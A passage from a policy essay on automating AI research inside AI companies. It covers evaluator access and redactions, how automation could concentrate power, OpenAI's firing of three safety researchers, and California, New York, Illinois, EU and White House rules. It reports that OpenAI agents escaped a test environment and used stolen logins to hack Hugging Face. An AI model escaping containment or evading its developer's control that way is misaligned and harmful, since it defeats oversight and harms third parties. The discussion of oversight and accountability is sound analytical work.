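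The redactions make the threshold's condition about cause harder to check than its condition about speed. Readers can use the index scores to redraw the trend lines, as dprkay did, and form an opinion about the speed, but they mostly have to rely on METR's judgement about the cause. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A second group of experts might therefore reach a different conclusion.

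Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, especially from a company whose chief executive had called for a slowdown in September. Knowing which methods worked could help competitors catch up and speed up the whole field. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

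The reason also applies only to publication, since a parliamentary committee or a regulator could read the evidence in confidence without passing it to a competitor. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought them acceptable in exchange for having a report. He suggests that Congress should ask to see the full version, and supports Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

Six weeks before the study came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. People would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but they would not have to trust its scientific judgement. Other companies could learn from the details, and scientists with no stake in going faster could join the discussion.

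Publishing evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator only announces a verdict, readers can't easily tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and a company could pick the friendliest evaluator. Cotra accepts that confidentiality makes perfect transparency impossible, but she thought METR had come fairly close in an earlier investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. She told careful readers of that investigation that their interpretation was about as good as hers, which would not be true for readers of the Anthropic study.

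Readers have some indirect reasons to take the verdict seriously. METR criticised the wording of Anthropic's public report, which an evaluator eager to please would probably not have done. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. These are reasons to trust METR, but they do not help anyone find a mistake in its analysis.

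In Bovens's terms, METR could question Anthropic and pass judgement, but the consequences were up to others. Forecasters changed their predicted dates, and journalists wrote about the redactions. Investors learned of the threshold from the filing, and they at least can sue a company that misleads them. But they care about the value of their shares, which may rise if AI speeds up research.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

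METR took no payment from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded through donations, although AI companies have given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. For this study, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. These were a small favour compared with a fee. METR depended more on access, without which it could not have done the study.

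The terms of that access have been changing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication of their review. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. But they relied only on the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers know what might block publication.

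METR expected different terms in future because of Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In that announcement, on 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The plan follows Anthropic's promise to the White House to use outside auditors or evaluators.

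Anthropic wrote that it wanted to be "publicly accountable" but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would therefore see that information on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic said an evaluator should, among other things, have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

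Embedding evaluators addresses a weakness of the earlier reviews, which is that someone who receives a finished report can check its reasoning but not what the company left out. An evaluator with an employee's access can come across a chart that nobody thought to mention. Embedding could also shorten the delay in assessing models, since METR judged the July models in November, when Anthropic already had newer ones.

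The last criterion is harder to meet. An evaluator who works inside the company, using its systems and tokens, depends on it to some extent to do her work, even if someone else pays her salary. Anthropic also chooses which organisations to admit, so even an honest evaluator has a reason to be tactful if she wants to return next year.

Outsiders may need this kind of access more over time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities most relevant to research are also becoming harder to measure. If public tests become less informative, most of the remaining evidence will be inside the companies.

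Anthropic could make its redactions less of a problem by letting two organisations examine the same confidential evidence and publish separate conclusions. The public still would not see the evidence, but if one organisation attributed 80 per cent of the speedup to AI and the other 40 per cent, people would at least know that the cause was in dispute. Competitors would not learn how Anthropic trains its models.

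## Which people still direct AI research: executives, employees and the public

If METR is right, people still make or supervise the most important research decisions at Anthropic, and it matters which people do. If agents do work that used to take hundreds of researchers, an executive may get more of what she asks for. Researchers would have less influence over her, and the company would have fewer employees who might speak up for the public.

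### How automation can move power to a few people

Tom Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves radically fewer human researchers, a handful of people could decide to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks from inside or outside the company. Charlotte Stix and colleagues similarly warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that when companies use AI internally before anyone outside sees it, a small group could gain power undetected while workers lost their leverage.

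For an AI company, the argument goes as follows:

1. Building a frontier model takes many people, and each of them sees part of the work.
2. Any of them can object, refuse to take part, leave or report wrongdoing. They are hard to replace, so executives have a reason to listen.
3. Agents become cheaper and faster than most of these people, and waiting for human colleagues slows the agents down. The company hires fewer researchers, or keeps them but gives them less of the important work.
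4. Fewer people then know what the company is doing, and a threat to resign costs it less.
5. The remaining decision-makers meet less resistance. An outsider who wants to bribe or threaten the company into something also has fewer people to deal with.

A company could take the first four steps by cutting costs and trying to keep up with its competitors, without anyone wanting more power.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the number of people can matter. Suppose 200 employees know about a dangerous project, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. If only five people know, it is about 10 per cent. Willingness matters as well. If fear of dismissal lowered each person's chance to half a per cent, a group of 200 would produce a report about 63 per cent of the time, roughly as often as a group of 50 people who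 were not afraid. (Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.)

In the accounting case, the executive wanted an honest product. Suppose instead that she secretly owned part of a software firm and wanted the model to steer customers towards it. With a human team, she would need people to write the practice problems, run the training and ignore the strange test results. She might need to give agents only one instruction, and the engineer would see only "improved supplier recommendations" among the day's forty changes. Someone independent of her might discover the scheme later in the agents' logs, if they had access to them.

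Executives could gain power over their staff without gaining control over the research. An executive who relies on agents' summaries could overrule any employee and still not notice what the agents were doing. So the spectator argument and the worry about concentrated power can both be true of the same company.

### Companies still have staff, rivals and boards

One reply is that AI companies still employ many researchers. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed the July 2026 open letter on pacing AI development. Automation could even increase hiring for a time, because a researcher who directs many agents produces more and so is worth more to the company.

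This is a good objection to any claim that the concentration has already happened. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because people can lose influence without losing their jobs. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they employ, and suggest that outsiders could estimate the number from public sources. But that number would not fall if a company moved half its researchers to projects that no longer affected its main model. It would be more useful to know how many people must learn of an important decision before the company can carry it out.

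Competition between companies offers some protection too. No single executive controls the whole field, and researchers who dislike what their company is doing can join another. But competition also gives each company a reason to replace people with agents, and rivals that also need fewer researchers are less likely to hire those who want to leave. Customers can hardly punish a company for misusing a model they have never heard of, although they can punish it for a bad product.

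Boards can dismiss executives, as OpenAI's did in November 2023 when it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his reinstatement. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors who had focused on safety lost their seats. The board had the formal power to remove Altman, but it could not run the company without its staff.

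Employees do not always act as a check on the chief executive. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had leverage because the company needed them, and they used it in the chief executive's favour. Their slogan during the dispute was "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and three safety researchers repeated it near the end of a letter in October 2026. If agents did most of the research, the slogan would be less true, and a board might find it easier to remove a chief executive. The chief executive could also ignore the staff more easily.

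Boards also depend on what people inside the company tell them. If agents write the reports and analyse the incidents, directors may learn only what the executives' agents select. Agents could also help directors if the board had its own, with access to the company's records and instructions from someone other than the chief executive.

AI systems might replace some of the resistance that people now provide. Agents at DeepMind's simulated conference objected to cheating and tried to report it. A company could train its agents to refuse plainly illegal orders and to alert the board, and such agents would not fear for their careers. But the executives they are meant to restrain usually control that training, and could remove the behaviour if there were no outside check.

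### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised to expand outside evaluators' access.

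OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang by 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact.

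OpenAI said it fired three safety researchers over a "breach of trust". It said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026) and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publicly describe any specific violation.

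The three gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they published on 8 October, and in posts on X. Their accounts differ from person to person:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
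| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak says the company told him this only verbally and without details. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and wrote that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". All three deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on security concerns about OpenAI's Astra model.

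Both sides agree that Wang opened the email and that Korbak and Balesni talked a great deal to people outside the company. They disagree about whether this broke the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas Korbak and colleagues write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Comparing the messages in question with a dated copy of the policies would probably settle much of the dispute.

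NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI says each of the three fired employees violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The researchers cannot answer allegations they have not heard. The company may have fair reasons to keep some details private, such as protecting secrets or the former employees, but Balesni publicly invited it to write to them with any specific concerns. METR declined to comment.

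The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes an earlier case, the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a co-author of the weak-to-strong experiments. Aschenbrenner was reportedly an ally of the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. A second group of dismissals makes retaliation somewhat easier to suspect. A more ordinary explanation is that safety researchers who work with outsiders handle confidential information close to the limit of what they may share, so they are more likely than most staff to share too much, or to appear to.

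### What the dismissals could change for those who stayed

Korbak and colleagues were mostly concerned about their former coworkers. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end in sudden dismissal, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

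OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators. NPR quotes a memo to staff in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Even if that is true, the dismissals could discourage people from speaking. An employee who knows a colleague was dismissed for copying a secret file can avoid copying secret files. If she knows only that three colleagues "mishandled sensitive information", and one of them says he was dismissed for how he talked to an evaluator, her safest course is to talk to evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this effect with clear written rules, without discussing anyone's case.

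Nobody has shown how large the effect is. The three described it after they had left, and they have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made a similar complaint in 2024, when he told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. A confidential survey by someone outside the company, repeated over time, would be much better evidence than either account.

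The case shows what employees can contribute. Korbak had helped find out why the reasoning of Astra-class models was becoming harder to monitor, and he and Balesni had helped investigate the company's most serious known incident. Balesni was also seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, and had earlier co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which warned about unchecked power inside AI companies. Neither side suggests that OpenAI replaced the three employees with AI, so the case is not an example of automation concentrating power.

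The case also shows how quickly a company can remove such people. OpenAI could carry on without three researchers, but it could not easily have lost the 394 who signed the July letter, so their numbers gave them some protection independent of whistleblower law. A company that needed only a few dozen researchers could much more easily dismiss everyone who disagreed.

### What the public wants and what it can find out

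Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a survey on 8 October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, in which 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

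The agreement across parties makes these results hard to dismiss as ordinary partisanship. But "somewhat concerned" can mean anything from a passing worry to real fear, and people who say AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their children or their electricity bills. The answers also don't show how much people would give up for a slower pace.

Even a large majority of the public can have very little effect on what a company does next week. People can vote, sue or stop buying a product, but these methods work slowly and only on things people know about. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. The paper identifies information that companies should disclose about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and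 governance. Without such disclosure, people may have no chance to object to a model until it has helped build the next one.

Employees have been one of the main ways for the public to find out what happens inside AI companies. They talk to journalists, testify, publish letters and explain things to friends. If automation reduced their number, the public would therefore lose some of its influence too, even if no law changed and no company became more secretive.

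At the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep a pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The members represent far more people than OpenAI's board does, but their letter could not by itself impose any consequence on the company.

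### Whether people should hand decisions to AI

In November, debate shifted to whether people should direct such decisions at all. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both said humans should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

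Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

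Some employees' views are not company policy, and the two executives who took the other side run competing AI businesses. There is also a serious case for handing some decisions to AI. If an AI system makes fewer fatal mistakes than a doctor or driver, insisting on human judgement would lead to more deaths.

Amodei's distinction fits AI research less well than it fits a car, where the passenger chooses the destination and can judge whether she has arrived. An agent that edits a training recipe is completing a task, but its choices may affect how a model answers millions of people's questions about medicine, money or politics. No person made those choices on their behalf, and most of them will never learn that there was a choice.

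"Keeping humans in charge" also doesn't specify which humans. The phrase would describe a company where three executives direct ten thousand agents and there are no staff who could refuse or outsiders who could inspect the work. Amodei's reference to democratic processes sets a higher standard, under which those executives would answer to people who do not work for them.

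## What laws and public commitments require of research inside AI companies

Laws can make executives answer to people who do not work for them. But most rules on AI apply when a company sells a system or uses it on the public, and automated research happens earlier, while the company uses one model to build the next. California, New York and Illinois have recently passed laws that cover some of this internal work. The European Union's AI Act covers less of it, and six American companies have made voluntary promises to the White House.

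### California's duties on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company becomes subject to the law when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model.

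Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

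These duties fill a gap that Clymer, Duan and colleagues noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025): the American and British AI institutes tested models only before external release, and had no way to track the models that companies used for their own research.

SB 53, however, lets each company decide most of what its framework requires. One developer's framework could require a named researcher to approve every change to a training recipe, while another's could let agents approve one another's changes. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of the large developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

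The duties also concern only extreme harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The harm from the invented accounting figures would fall far below this threshold.

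### An attack that was too small to report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
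- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before any harm has happened, so it is the one most likely to matter for research.

The law's first big test came when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. The agents' conduct resembled two items in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. But nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

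Without a high reporting threshold, a small state office could be overwhelmed by reports of agents misusing a password. But regulators learn a lot from near misses, which is why aviation authorities collect them. OpenAI disclosed this attack voluntarily, but a company might not disclose the next one. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it.

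Late amendments weakened SB 53. According to a California Assembly analysis, they limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's basic design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and lets public bodies check the results. The report also concedes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure it is told enough about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. At present the law relies more on trust than on verification, as the public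 cannot request the incident reports or the summaries on internal use. It will receive only an anonymised annual summary of incidents, starting in January 2027.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

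This protection is strong for the people it covers. But it would not cover the engineer in the accounting case, because her job is to approve changes, not to manage catastrophic risk. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. The same late amendments removed protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that these changes narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

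SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, which leaves out outside evaluators. Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say that the company objected to how, or how much, they talked to outside safety organisations. Their work may well have made them covered employees, but the law would probably not protect those conversations, even if their account is true. The people best able to understand a technical warning are therefore among the riskiest for an employee to tell.

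The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, trainees and former staff, and extends to breaches of the AI Act. It is less clear how much it would help someone who works in San Francisco.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53, including its four kinds of incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore probably not have to be reported under New York's law either.

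New York is stricter on several points. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to each company's schedule for summaries on internal use. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them to develop or operate a frontier model in the state, though the fine for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

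The office's power to write further rules, including new reporting requirements, may be the most useful difference, because the office could respond to another case like Hugging Face without waiting for the legislature. But the act has no whistleblower section and does not give injured people a new right to sue.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that auditors must assess whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, examine its internal controls and identify material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to give the full report to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois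 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. All three state laws may be short-lived. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on model development for three years.

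### The European Union's research exemption

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, guard against trusting them too readily, override their output and stop them. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most high-risk duties, in many cases until December 2027.

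This is close to what philosophers mean by meaningful control, but it applies only to certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, and not to AI research. An AI company that used an agent to screen applicants for a research job would have to give someone the power to overrule it, but the company could let an agent decide what its next model learns without giving anyone that power.

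The act also exempts AI systems and models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. This exemption makes sense for a university studying a small model in isolation, since a regulator needs to know little about that work, but it makes less sense for a company whose research agents can reach the internet.

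The act sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks (including any that arise from development), keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

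A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the law. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must always consider the risk of loss of control, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can contribute to such risks.

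However, these duties apply only once the company puts the model on the European market. By then it may have used the model in research for months, and a model it keeps to itself may never come under the rules. The EU therefore has less reach into purely internal work than California, although its fines are the largest and California's are tiny.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

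The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

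These commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before the auditor has seen any documents. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

State law could already make some of it indirectly enforceable. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that lied about an audit of those risks might be liable under the law. If the company committed to the audit in its published framework, failing to carry it out would be a violation. The same would apply to any thresholds for the speed of research that it included in the framework.

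The main instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Does it reach research before release? | Who answers, and to whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Partly, through duties on internal use and some incidents | Developers, to California's emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Partly, as in California | Developers, to a new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
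| Illinois law, from January 2027 | Partly, with yearly audits from 2028 | Developers, to the state's emergency agency and attorney general | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Partly, if the model is for the European market | Developers, to the European Commission | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Possibly, depending on each company's controls | Six companies, to their boards and informally to the White House | None |

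None of these laws or commitments clearly requires a person at the company to understand how agents trained its next model. The AI Act perhaps comes closest, since it requires developers to document the key design choices in training and the reasons for them, but an agent could write that document.

Clymer and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 20 experts from several countries, put such understanding first among four minimum safeguards. The others are tools to detect AI agents misusing computing power, rapid disclosure of new catastrophic risks to governments, and security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing the software. The state laws at least partly cover disclosure and security, but they leave understanding, and mostly the misuse of computing power, to each company's framework.

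The experts wanted developers to have the first two safeguards by the time agents had automated most internal research. They defined this as the point at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have passed that point. If its staff really produce four times as much with AI, the company would lose three-quarters of their output by giving up AI, but about half by laying off half of them. A twofold gain would put the company at the threshold, because it would lose about half either way.

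### Whether there are enough auditors

Legislators have doubted that enough people could do these audits. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Illinois allowed about a year and a half, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes as time to build the necessary expertise. The companies in the White House accord gave themselves three months, but only to hire someone for the work.

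This work would not need many people. METR studied Anthropic's research with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, so similar studies of all six companies at once would take about fifteen people. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time per company each quarter, or roughly twelve full-time auditors for six companies, plus their training.

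Finding fifteen people who are both qualified and independent is harder. An auditor has to know how companies train frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for one of those companies or used to. The contributors to *Trust but Verify* illustrate how small the field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

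Large accounting and consulting firms have many more staff and long experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. Such checks may be most of what the law requires for the Illinois audit. In the accounting case, such a firm could confirm that a second AI had reviewed the agent's change and that the engineer had signed it. It would probably not notice that the "low-value data" had taught the model to ask about missing records.

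Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but nobody has yet settled what these are for a frontier model. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against decades of rules, while an AI auditor has to judge whether a test of dangerous behaviour was good enough, which experts disagree about. The EU's code lets a signatory that searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator go ahead without one, provided that it takes the extra uncertainty into account.

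Companies may also try to limit what an audit reveals. Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if a company's lawyers control what the auditor writes down, the public will learn less from the audit.

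### China's principle of human control

After Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A Chinese government expert committee had used nearly the same words in its 2021 ethical norms for AI. By this it meant that people should be able to decide whether to accept an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system at any time.

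These norms apply to research as well as products, but they are principles and carry no penalties of their own. China's binding rules on generative AI services exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. So, as in Europe, the main product rules do not cover a research agent that works only inside a company.

China also regulates research directly. Trial measures in force since December 2023 require institutions to submit some research to an ethics review before it starts. Outside experts must review certain projects again, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health, and on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. The second category shows that the Chinese state is concerned with political control as well as accidents. The measures do not specifically list automated AI research.

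Human control includes the individual user's power to switch a system off in the ethical norms, but in a statement between two presidents it could mean little more than that governments should stay in charge. Neither meaning covers whether a researcher has to understand what an agent does to the next model.

### When an AI system wrote the faulty part

Most harm from automated research would fall below the thresholds for catastrophe, so injured people would have to rely on ordinary liability law. An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot order it to pay damages. If an agent's change makes an accounting model invent figures, the customers' claim is against the company that sold them the model. It does not matter to them whether an employee or an agent made the change.

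In a 2024 case before a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about fares. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, now bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

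Such a company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. In a claim for negligence, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. By a formula from Judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that giving the new model a few accounts with missing records and reading its answers would have cost $200, that the chance of a serious fault was 1 per cent, and that such a fault would cost customers $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000, so skipping the test was negligent. A company that had tested carefully and met a wholly new kind of failure would have a much better defence, and some victims might then recover nothing.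 This is the part of Matthias's responsibility gap that the law has not closed.

Product liability can close more of the gap, because the injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. A new EU directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. A manufacturer may escape liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test does not depend on what the company's own staff knew, so a company could not defend itself by showing that none of them understood what the agent did.

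The directive protects individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data. Businesses whose accounts contained invented figures could not claim under it and would have to rely on their contracts, which often cap what a software supplier has to pay.

A company that buys its research agent from another developer can try to recover some of its losses from that supplier, but a frontier developer whose own model helps build the successor has no supplier to turn to. Recursive self-improvement would make responsibility simpler in this respect, because the same company would have made the tool, used it and sold the result. Victims could also benefit from agents' logs, which may record who decided what in far more detail than most human teams do.

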